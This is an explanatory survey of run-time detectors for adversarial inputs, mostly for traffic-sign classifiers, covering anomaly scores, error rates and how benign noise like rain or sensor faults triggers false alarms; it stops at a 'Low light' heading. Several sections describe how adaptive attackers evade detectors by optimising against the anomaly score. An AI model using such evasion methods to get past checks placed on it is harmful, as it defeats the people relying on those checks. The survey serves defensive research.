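# Detecting adversarial inputs at run time: the limits of anomaly detection and the problem of benign noise

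## What a run-time detector does

A run-time detector inspects every input to a machine-learning model while the system is in use, and either passes the input or flags it. It is meant to stop adversarial inputs, which someone has altered or built to make the model err. Researchers have built such detectors for image classifiers, for network traffic and for the text that goes into language models. A detector can miss an adversarial input that an attacker has made to look ordinary, and it can flag a harmless input that looks unusual because of rain, darkness or failing hardware.

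Suppose a camera behind a car's windshield reads road signs at ten frames a second. Such cameras are common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras for at least 13.

A car's camera turns the light from a stop sign into a grid of numbers, the frame. A neural network then gives the frame a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 25", and the car displays the label or acts on it. A detector adds a second computation, which reduces the frame to one number, the anomaly score. A higher score means that the frame is less like normal data. The car uses the network's label unless the score is above a fixed threshold. In that case, the detector flags the frame and the car turns to a fallback, such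 as waiting a tenth of a second for the next frame, keeping the last sign it read, slowing down, or handing control to the driver. Researchers call the refusal to act on an input rejection or abstention, and they call the share of inputs on which the system does act its coverage.

### Adversarial inputs and benign noise

The best-known doctored sign comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier they had built read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They searched for a single arrangement of stickers that worked across many pictures of the sign, taken at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting, and they confined it to patches that resemble graffiti. The stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and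 in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the sign, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which uses a dotted sticker on the camera itself.

The technical literature usually defines adversarial inputs by their effect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an input $x$ as natural if it came about benignly, and $x'$ as adversarial if it is close to $x$ but the classifier gives it a different label. This definition excludes failed attacks, which also matter to someone guarding a system. A definition by intent includes them.

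Researchers define "close" with a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, the largest change to an input that they assume an attacker makes, so that $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $d$. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, which a person would hardly notice. Other measures count the altered pixels or take the Euclidean distance. The first measure is a poor fit for stickers, because they change a small part of the picture by a lot. Eykholt and colleagues therefore restricted where the pattern could go and penalised its size without capping it.

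Benign noise is any change to an input that has no malicious cause. It can come from rain, snow, low light, transmission errors or sensor faults. A sensor fault makes the sensor report wrong values and may be transient, as when a few rows of one frame are garbled, or permanent, as when a column of pixels is dead in every frame from then on.

The wider term "out-of-distribution data" covers both adversarial inputs and benign noise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2e2025, defines it as data from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so a sign under snow, a foreign sign and a sign with an attacker's stickers on it can all be out-of-distribution.

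### Abnormal, malicious, misclassified

An anomaly score measures how much a frame differs from normal data. The car's maker would rather know whether someone is attacking the car, or whether the network is about to misclassify the sign. An unusual frame, an attack and a misclassification can each easily occur without the other two, though they are tempting to treat as the same thing.

Some frames are abnormal but neither adversarial nor misclassified. Eykholt and colleagues include a photograph of a real stop sign with graffiti on it, which they think most people would not find suspicious. The frame is unusual if the training data held only clean signs. But the vandal was not trying to fool a neural network, and the network may well read the sign correctly.

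An input can also be malicious without looking unusual or causing an error. Eykholt and colleagues point out that digital perturbations can be too small for a camera to pick up. If an attacker printed a stop sign with such a perturbation, the camera frame would look like a clean stop sign and the network would label it as one. More often, a failed attack does leave visible traces. Wang and colleagues tested published sticker attacks, designed to hide a sign from the car, on four commercial car models. In 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car, the attack had no effect, and the car recognized the sign even though it was malicious and visibly odd. In the other two, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

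A network can also misclassify inputs that nobody has tampered with. One of the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built had 91% accuracy on its test set, so it mislabelled 9% of unaltered signs. Many of those were presumably unremarkable pictures, which an anomaly detector would not flag.

Raindrops can mislead a classifier by chance, and an attacker can also imitate them. For *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023), Liu, Lu and colleagues sprayed water at random on a sheet of glass and moved it about between a camera and a screen for five seconds per image. In over half of the cases, at least one frame of the video misled the classifier, which is a much weaker result than misleading it in half of all frames. Those frames were abnormal and misclassified, though there was no attacker. *AdvRain* (2023) searched at random for the most damaging positions for 20 imitation raindrops on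 the lens, and the drops lowered the accuracy of VGG19, a standard image classifier, by more than 45%. Liu and colleagues also trained a generator to draw harmful drops and compared its pictures with real ones, using a statistical distance between sets of images. The generated drops lay at a distance of 34.0 from one half of a collection of real raindrop photographs, close to the distance of 33.3 between the two halves.

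A detector that flags a frame with natural rain on the lens gives a useful warning that the network may misread the sign, but the flag is wrong if it is meant to report an attack. The standard error measures count flags as reports of attacks, so a flag on a legitimate frame is a false alarm even where the network would have misread the frame.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Both depend on where the engineer sets the threshold.

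Suppose a detector scores fourteen frames and flags every frame that scores above a threshold (the numbers here are invented). Ten frames are legitimate and score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The one that scores 14 has a raindrop in the middle of the picture. The other four frames are adversarial and score 7, 10, 13 and 15.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
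| 9 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 6 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also discards more good frames. The raindrop scores higher than three of the four attacks, so no threshold can catch every attack without false alarms unless the scoring method improves.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random legitimate one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The fourteen frames form 40 pairs of one adversarial and one legitimate frame, and the adversarial frame scores higher in 33 of them, so the AUROC is 0.825. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

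An AUROC of 0.825 averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, but a car runs at only one. At ten frames a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of even 1% flags a legitimate frame every ten seconds on average. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of attacks at that false-alarm rate. The rate also depends on which legitimate frames the tester used, so one measured in dry daylight may not hold in the rain.

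Measured results can be much worse than the invented ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two detectors and tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that the detectors' designers had made no claims about. Catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of legitimate images, while flagging 40% of all images at random would have caught 40% of attacks.

All of these rates are per frame, but a driver needs the car to read each sign correctly. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have detected it, and keep it until the car has passed. A few false alarms during the approach to a real stop sign may therefore do no harm, because the system needs only one good frame. But one missed frame is also enough for it to store a fake sign. If a fake sign is in view for two seconds and would fool the network in each of the twenty frames, the detector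 has to flag all twenty to keep the sign from being stored. At a detection rate of 90%, with independent misses, the chance of doing so is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Consecutive frames look alike, so the misses would not be independent and the true figure could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. One with limited knowledge may know the detector's type and training method, and can train a substitute to practise on. One with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters and designs inputs to get past both the classifier and the detector. An adaptive attacker is one who takes the detector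 into account.

A detector can do far worse against an attacker who knows about it. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied adds an extra label, "adversarial", to the classifier and trains it on examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks from someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly against the retrained classifier. The algorithm looks for a small change to the image that produces a label of the attacker's choice, so the extra label is just one more to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined with adaptive attacks like this one.

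Researchers disagree about how much a real attacker would know about a car. Eykholt and colleagues assume full knowledge of the network, arguing that an attacker could approximate it by reverse-engineering the vehicle. But Wang and colleagues argue that commercial sign readers are closed and that no general method for reverse-engineering them exists yet. They built their own attacks on publicly available substitute models, and these attacks had low success rates.

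Outside the laboratory, attackers may not bother with optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues relay a case from a commercial detector of phishing webpages, which sends inputs it classifies with low confidence to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A detector that stops only unsophisticated attackers can therefore still be worth having, although its detection rate is little evidence of how well it would stop sophisticated ones.

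### Why detection looked easier, and what NIST says of it

By 2017, Carlini and Wagner write, most defences that tried to make a network label adversarial inputs correctly had proved ineffective. Researchers therefore turned to detection, which appeared easier. A detector only has to flag an image of a stop sign with stickers on it as abnormal, without identifying the sign.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, formalizes a detector as a classifier with one additional output, $\bot$, for "rejected". A robust classifier must give the right label to every version of an input within distance $\epsilon$. A robust detector may give each altered version either the right label or $\bot$. It must still label the unaltered input correctly, and rejecting that input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could score perfectly by rejecting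 everything.

Vassilev and colleagues note that knowing a model is under attack would also give defenders a chance to respond before the model leaks information or does something harmful. But in their section on evasion attacks, NIST's term for using adversarial inputs against a deployed model, they cite the ten broken detectors and conclude that detecting adversarial examples is "as difficult as building a defense". They do not include detection among the three classes of mitigation that have proved resilient: adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data; randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely label when random noise is added to the input; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that small changes cannot alter the label. All three reduce accuracy or take extra computing time.

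Later in the taxonomy, NIST makes an even stronger claim, that detection is "equivalent to robust classification". This goes slightly beyond what Tramèr proved, which is that someone with a robust detector for changes of up to $\epsilon$ could use it to build a robust classifier for changes of up to $\epsilon/2$, given unlimited computing time. For language models, NIST still lists detection schemes among the mitigations for malicious instructions hidden in outside text, but warns that no current mitigation gives full protection and that designers may want to assume some attacks will succeed. On anomaly scores, Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial examples may be out of distribution or may come from the same distribution as the training data.

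## How detectors score an input and how attackers respond

To score a frame, a detector needs a description of normal data and a measure of how far the frame departs from it. Designers have measured this departure in the network's internal values, the pixels, the network's predictions and the processor's power consumption. These measurements don't depend on why a frame is unusual, so benign noise can raise each of them much as an attack does.

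### Distance in feature space

A neural network turns pixels into a label through a series of layers. One of the last layers produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the picture contains. Pictures of stop signs have similar features, so if we plot each picture as a point with one axis per feature, the stop signs form a cloud. A picture that the network labels "stop" but that lies far outside this cloud is suspect.

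The Mahalanobis distance measures how far outside the cloud a point lies, and allows for the cloud being wider in some directions than in others. An engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each label $c$, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of a new frame, its score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

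$$s(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose two features vary independently across normal images, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A frame that differs from the mean by 4 on the first feature scores $4^2/4 = 4$. A frame that differs by 2 on the second scores higher, $2^2/0.25 = 16$, because normal images vary much less on that feature.

Benign noise gets a high score in the same way. If all the training images show signs in dry daylight, some features will hardly vary, and a little rain that shifts one of them will raise the score a lot.

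Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses the same features but doesn't assume that each label has one tidy cloud. It compares the frame with every training image $s$ in the set $X_t$ that carries the label $t$ the network has just given:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each nearby training image adds almost 1 to the sum, and each distant one adds almost nothing. The parameter $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. $\mathrm{KDE}(x)$ is high for normal frames, so the anomaly score is $-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x)$.

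Feature-space scores have done poorly on large collections of varied pictures. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, compared KDE with their own detector on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million photographs. Extracting the training features for KDE took about 36 hours and storing them took 4.8 GB, but KDE's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.55, about chance. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, write that Mahalanobis distance and similar statistics often lose their effectiveness on deeper networks and more complex data.

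### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ compresses a picture into a short code, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the picture from the code. Engineers train the pair on normal pictures until the output is close to the input, and then use the remaining difference as the score:

$$s(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

The code is too short to hold every possible image, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild patterns that are common in its training data. It smooths or omits uncommon patterns, which makes the reconstruction error large where they occur.

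An autoencoder tends to reconstruct a raindrop on the lens or a band of garbled rows poorly if its training pictures had neither. Both change some pixels by a lot. An adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel by very little, possibly less than the autoencoder's ordinary error on gravel or leaves. Raw reconstruction error may therefore be much higher for the raindrop than for the attack.

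MagNet, a detector from 2017, avoids some of this by running the rebuilt picture through the classifier and comparing the prediction with the one for the original picture. Kantaros and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 for MagNet on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. They have no figure for ImageNet because their autoencoder had not finished training after two weeks.

### Disagreement between predictions

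Adversarial perturbations are often delicate. The perturbation pushes the network to a wrong label, but a small further change to the picture can push it back, whereas the label of an ordinary picture usually survives. Feature squeezing exploits this by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing the picture. If $g(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for all the labels, and $x'_1, x'_2, \dots$ are the squeezed copies, the score is the largest total change in the probabilities:

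$$s(x) = \max_i \|g(x) - g(x'_i)\|_1$$

VisionGuard, the detector that Kantaros and colleagues built, makes a single copy by saving the picture as a JPEG file at a quality of 92%, which discards fine detail. It then compares the two lists of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. The divergence depends on which list comes first, and VisionGuard uses the smaller value:

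$$s(x) = \min\big(D_{KL}(g(x)\,\|\,g(x')),\; D_{KL}(g(x')\,\|\,g(x))\big)$$

Suppose the network gives a frame probabilities of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "speed limit 25", and compression changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The two divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, so the score is 0.23. If compression had not changed the probabilities, the score would have been zero.

VisionGuard needs no training data of its own, and it worked better on large images than on small ones. Across three kinds of attack, its AUROC ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1 on ImageNet and from 0.77 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10, where it was often a little worse than KDE and MagNet. These figures also reflect how well it detected clean images that the classifier got wrong, because Kantaros and colleagues counted those as things to detect. Their ImageNet classifier was 73.4% accurate, so this included roughly a quarter of the clean images. Checking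 one ImageNet image took 0.08 seconds on average, which is most of the 0.1 seconds available per frame in a car that processes ten frames a second.

Benign noise raises this kind of score when it puts an input close to the boundary between two labels. A sign half covered in snow, for example, may be so close that JPEG compression alone changes its label. Kantaros and colleagues found that mild random noise left the score about the same, and they infer that dust on a lens would cause no false alarms. But they only counted noisy pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly, which excludes the ones whose predictions were most likely to be unstable.

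*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) describes a later version of VisionGuard that takes a majority vote over the frames of a traffic sign video. The vote should remove isolated false alarms, but it won't help much with a raindrop that stays on the lens, because the drop is in every frame.

It is also possible to leave the picture alone and vary the network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, and a detector can run the same picture through, say, 30 such thinned-out networks $F_r$ and measure how much their outputs vary:

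$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

If all $L$ outputs are the same, $U(x)$ is zero.

AEGIS, the 2026 design from Boughdiri and colleagues, combines several measures of disagreement. It makes ten altered copies of each picture, using flips, small distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, masking and JPEG compression. From these it computes how often the label changes, how many copies disagree with the majority label, how uncertain the predictions are, and how closely the features in an early and a middle layer match their average over the copies. A small network turns these five numbers into "evidence" $e_i$ for each of six categories (clean and five kinds of attack). The uncertainty of the verdict is $u = 6/\sum_i (e_i + 1)$. With no evidence for any category, $u$ is 1, and with a total of 54 units of evidence it is 0.1.

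AEGIS also contains a network trained directly on examples of the five kinds of attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the complete system had an average AUROC of about 0.92. It did best on simple one-step perturbations (0.96) and worst on geometric distortions such as rotations and warps (0.88). The network trained on attacks wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean pictures, which would be about one every two and a half seconds at ten frames a second. The design treats motion blur and brightness changes as harmless variations, but adding them to a frame that is already dark or blurred may change its label. Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that physical-world robustness and adaptive attacks remain concerns.

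### Detectors that learn from attacks

A designer can train a network to recognise attacks and use its output as the score instead of choosing a formula. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) did this in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, using the extra label for adversarial inputs described earlier, which they call an outlier class. The score is the probability of that label. They tested the method on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. The network caught more than 80% of attacks on two of the three. On the third it often missed them, but attackers had to make changes more than 150% larger to mislead the classifier.

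Training a network on clean and attacked pictures gives it a boundary between the two. If neither group included rainy pictures, the training doesn't determine which side of the boundary a rainy picture will fall on.

Grosse and colleagues began from a more general argument. The adversarial inputs for a label must have a different distribution from the training data, they reason, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They therefore applied a standard statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a set of $n$ known clean inputs $x_i$ and a set of $m$ suspicious ones $y_j$, the MMD is the largest gap that any function $f$ from some family $\mathcal{F}$ can produce between their averages:

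$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j) \right)$$

The test checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with the gaps that occur when both sets come from the same source.

This test needs a batch of inputs. With a single suspicious input, the second average is just the value of $f$ for that input, and even a normal picture differs from the average picture in many ways. Grosse and colleagues found that about 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for a confident result. A camera recording ten frames a second would take five seconds to collect that many, and because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, they would carry much less information than 50 separate pictures. Even then, the test can only show that the batch contains an attack, not which frame to reject.

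The general argument is also weaker than it seems. Classifiers make mistakes on ordinary data, so an attacker might find misclassified inputs that belong to the normal distribution. A difference that is detectable in principle may also be too small to detect with the available data. When Carlini and Wagner applied the MMD test to adversarial images from a stronger attack, it failed to distinguish 100 adversarial digits from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

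### Consistency between tasks

A car's camera network often performs more than one task. It may estimate how far away every pixel is (depth estimation) and assign each pixel to a category such as road, car or pedestrian (segmentation). In a normal scene, the results should be consistent. For example, the outline of a parked van appears as an edge in the camera image, a jump in distance, and a border between two categories.

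Klingner, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built a detector on this. It extracts the edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation map, and compares each pair of edge maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures are. For a pair of edge maps $e^{(k)}$ and $e^{(\kappa)}$, the detector records a warning if

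$$\mathrm{SSIM}\big(e^{(k)}, e^{(\kappa)}\big) < \theta^{(k,\kappa)}$$

and it flags the frame if at least two of the three pairs give a warning. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds $\theta$ so that 5% of clean images raise a false alarm. Their network handles 20 frames a second, so at full speed that is one false alarm a second, even in good conditions.

The detector was tested on two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. Perturbation strength here is the root-mean-square change in pixel value, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale. The FGSM attack changes the image in one step, while the PGD attack takes many small steps.

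| Attack and data | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, KITTI | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| PGD, KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| FGSM, Cityscapes | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

On KITTI, the detector catches only 5% or 6% of the weakest attacks, which is no better than flagging frames at random. Klingner and colleagues report that even weak attacks, using PGD at strengths up to 4, can badly mislead the network without being detected. They suggest using more robust training against small perturbations and the detector against large ones. They also warn that the detector may miss changes confined to a small part of the image, such as a sticker on a sign.

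Benign random noise also disrupts the edges, covering the image with false ones that have no counterpart in the depth map, and it degrades both outputs. The detector flagged Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, about as often as it flagged attacks of the same strength.

### Measuring the processor's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects adversarial inputs from the processor's power consumption and the network's output label, without examining the picture or the network's other outputs. It is designed for small networks that run on microcontrollers, where the user may have bought the network as a sealed program. A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is handling, so an adversarial input that produces unusual values inside the network should also produce an unusual power trace.

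Before deployment, the user records the power consumption for about a hundred clean inputs per label, filters out the noise and picks one recording per label as a template. At run time, the detector makes one recording while the processor computes the final layer, and correlates it with the template for the label the network has just given. It then uses a t-test to compare this correlation with those of the clean inputs, and flags the input if the p-value is below $10^{-5}$. Paul and Zuzak report 40 missed attacks and no false alarms across 318,400 inputs, two microcontrollers and three networks. The check adds about 1.6 milliseconds.

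There is something odd about the statistics. The published formula is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of a sample of size $n$. If the sample is the 100 clean correlations and $\mu_0$ is the new one, then a new value only half a standard deviation from the mean gives $t = 5$, which is already below the $10^{-5}$ threshold. Most clean inputs would be flagged. The reported absence of false alarms makes more sense if the calculation divides by $s$ alone, in which case the detector flags values more than about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean.

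The score depends on the state of the hardware as well as the input. Paul and Zuzak say that a hardware malfunction, an ageing chip or an updated model can also trigger the detector, which can't distinguish between these causes. They recommend re-recording the clean traces periodically.

### What an adaptive attacker does

An adaptive attacker treats a low anomaly score as a second goal alongside the wrong label, and looks for an $x'$ that satisfies

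$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad C(x') \ne C(x), \qquad s(x') \le \tau$$

where $C$ is the classifier's label and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. The search method can stay much the same. Attack algorithms work by estimating how small changes to the pixels would affect the label, and most anomaly scores are also computed from the pixels, so the same kind of estimate is available for them. The attacker doesn't need to make the input perfectly normal either. Any score below the threshold will do, and the threshold has to leave room for nearly all the legitimate inputs, including the odd-looking ones.

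Carlini and Wagner did more than evade the KDE detector's threshold. They produced adversarial digits with a higher density than half of the training images. A density threshold strict enough to flag those digits would also flag half of the clean data.

Their 2017 study covers ten detectors from seven papers, including the outlier class and MMD test from Grosse and colleagues. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an adaptive attacker, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple data. The table gives some of the individual results. The last column compares the average size of the change an adaptive attacker needed with the size needed to fool the same kind of network without the defence.

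| Defence and data | Result against an unaware attacker | Change needed by an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label, digits | caught 98.5% | 1.1 times |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | 1.3 times |
| Blurring the image, digits | undid 80% of attacks | no increase |
| Kernel density, digits | effective (no rate given) | 1.9 times |
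| Dropout disagreement, digits | caught 75% | 1.8 times |
| Dropout disagreement, CIFAR-10 | caught 95% | about 5 times |

The attacker didn't always need access to the detector's internals. Against KDE, an attacker with only 5% of the training data could build a substitute, and attacks on the substitute worked on the real detector without larger changes to the input. To test the extra-label defence, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other half. Attacks carried over from one network to the other 98% of the time, with or without the defence. This setting favours the attacker more than a closed commercial system does, where Wang and colleagues found that attacks rarely carried over.

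### How much a failed attack proves

In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, the dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack. They then worked out why the attack's search was getting stuck and changed its objective so that each image had to fool many versions of the network with units randomly removed. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector, so the 60% detection rate had overstated the detector's strength because the first attack was poorly chosen.

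In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors circumvented thirteen published defences, including some detectors. The designers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues evaded four recent detectors with a method called Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent (O-PGD). They argued that earlier attacks often focused so much on either fooling the classifier or evading the detector that they failed at the other. O-PGD is designed to prevent this. According to Klingner and colleagues, it fooled most of the best detectors for image classification.

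Klingner and colleagues also tried O-PGD on their own edge detector, and it wasn't noticeably better at evading detection than ordinary attacks. On KITTI the detector caught 26% of the O-PGD images at strength 4 and 99% at strength 16. They then designed an attack that tries to mislead both the depth and segmentation outputs while keeping the edges consistent. This barely changed the detection rate, which on KITTI at strength 4 rose from 26% to 28%. They conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge can't fool the detector.

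That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The detector compares the edges of the final segmentation map, where each pixel has one category, and an attack algorithm can't track how small changes to the input affect that map. The attack therefore used the category probabilities, which change more smoothly, and it may have failed because they were a poor substitute. But this detector may plausibly be harder to evade than most, because an attacker has to ruin the depth and segmentation maps while keeping their edges in agreement with the picture, and ruined maps tend to have edges in the wrong places. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

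There is less evidence about the power-trace detector. Paul and Zuzak's attacker knows the threshold, starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it until the detector stops flagging the input. In all 500 runs, the input no longer fooled the classifier by that point. But this attacker uses the detector's score only to decide when to stop shrinking the perturbation, not to choose which pixels to change or in which direction. An attacker without access to the device can't measure its power consumption directly, but Paul and Zuzak found that inputs with unusual power traces also had unusual values in the network's final layer, which someone with a copy of the network could compute.

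Kantaros and colleagues are more cautious about VisionGuard. They say an attacker who includes its score in the search may bypass it, and they propose choosing the transformation at random for each picture so that the attacker can't predict the score. In a preliminary test, when the attacker's estimate of the score was far off, the AUROC fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The natural next attack would be to average over the random choices, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout.

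### A case where evasion reduced the damage

The best recent evidence for detection comes from robotics. Some robots use a world model, a network that predicts a short stretch of the future from the current camera image, and a planner that picks an action based on that prediction. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) made small changes to the camera image to distort the prediction. They measured the damage, which they call corruption, as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so zero means the attack had no effect.

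The detector uses the world model itself, which generates predictions by starting from noise and correcting it step by step. The detector adds a little noise to a finished prediction and uses the size of the model's correction as the anomaly score. A large correction means that the prediction is unlike the futures the model has learned. At a perturbation budget of 0.2 or more, the score separated clean and attacked predictions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. At a budget of 0.1, the AUROC was 0.89, and the detector caught 62% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

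Chen and colleagues then let the attacker trade corruption against a low score, with a weight $\lambda$ on the score:

| Weight on evasion ($\lambda$) | Corruption | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

With the largest weight, the attacker gets past the detector but loses more than three quarters of the attack's effect. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this trade-off, because corrupting a prediction means moving it away from natural futures, which is what the detector measures.

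The table supports a trade-off, but a milder one than the step from 0.279 to 0.064 suggests. An AUROC of 0.06 means that attacked predictions nearly always look *more* normal than clean ones, but the attacker only needs them to look equally normal, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. That point lies somewhere between the second and third rows, where the attacker would keep between 56% and 86% of the original corruption. Even the third row's corruption of 0.156 is well above the 0.013 that random noise causes at a budget of 0.2, and it exceeds the 0.1 limit past which one of the paper's own checks treats a prediction as untrustworthy.

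It's also unclear how much corruption a robot can tolerate. One robot that used the predictions only as a rough guide, and kept correcting itself using the camera, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts under a strong attack, compared with 97.8% without one. Another, which chose its actions by comparing predicted futures, succeeded in 5% of attempts under a very small perturbation and in 70% under random noise of the same size. But Chen and colleagues ran the second experiment on a single task and didn't combine it with the evasion test. The evasion test covers four tasks, all in simulation.

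### When evasion costs the attacker something

Evasion seems to be hard when the score measures the same thing the attacker wants to change, which is roughly the case with the world model. An attacker has much more freedom against an image classifier, because the goal is only a different label and a picture can vary in a great many ordinary-looking ways. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each clean image with its nearest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had the higher KDE density 80% of the time. Most adversarial images therefore scored as more normal than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade detection.

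The variety of the legitimate data matters for the same reason. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels around the border are almost always exactly black, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. One of the ten detectors worked on digits mainly because of that border, and an attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the same detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images. A car's camera records far more variety than either collection contains. Making a detector tolerate rain and darkness means widening the range of inputs it accepts as normal, which also gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

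Randomness also forces attackers to make larger changes, as the fivefold increase for dropout on CIFAR-10 shows. But the original change was so small that people still couldn't see one five times as large. For digits, changes nearly twice the usual size were just beginning to show. Whether larger changes hinder an attacker depends on whether anyone looks at the input. A person who reviews uploaded photographs might notice a distorted one, but nobody checks a car's camera frames before the car acts on them. The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues were in plain view from the start.

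Kantaros and colleagues suggest that computing time could also limit attackers. The strongest attack they used took more than 16 seconds for one ImageNet picture, and longer if it also had to evade a detector. That is too slow to alter a live video feed frame by frame, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign can do the computing beforehand.

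## How faults, darkness and precipitation resemble attacks

Darkness, failing hardware and bad weather change a sensor's data in different ways. Darkness adds noise to every pixel, a drop on the lens blurs one patch of the image, and fog lowers the contrast of distant objects. A detector's anomaly score rises only if the change affects the property the detector measures, so the same detector can miss fog but flag a few dead pixels.

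### Low light

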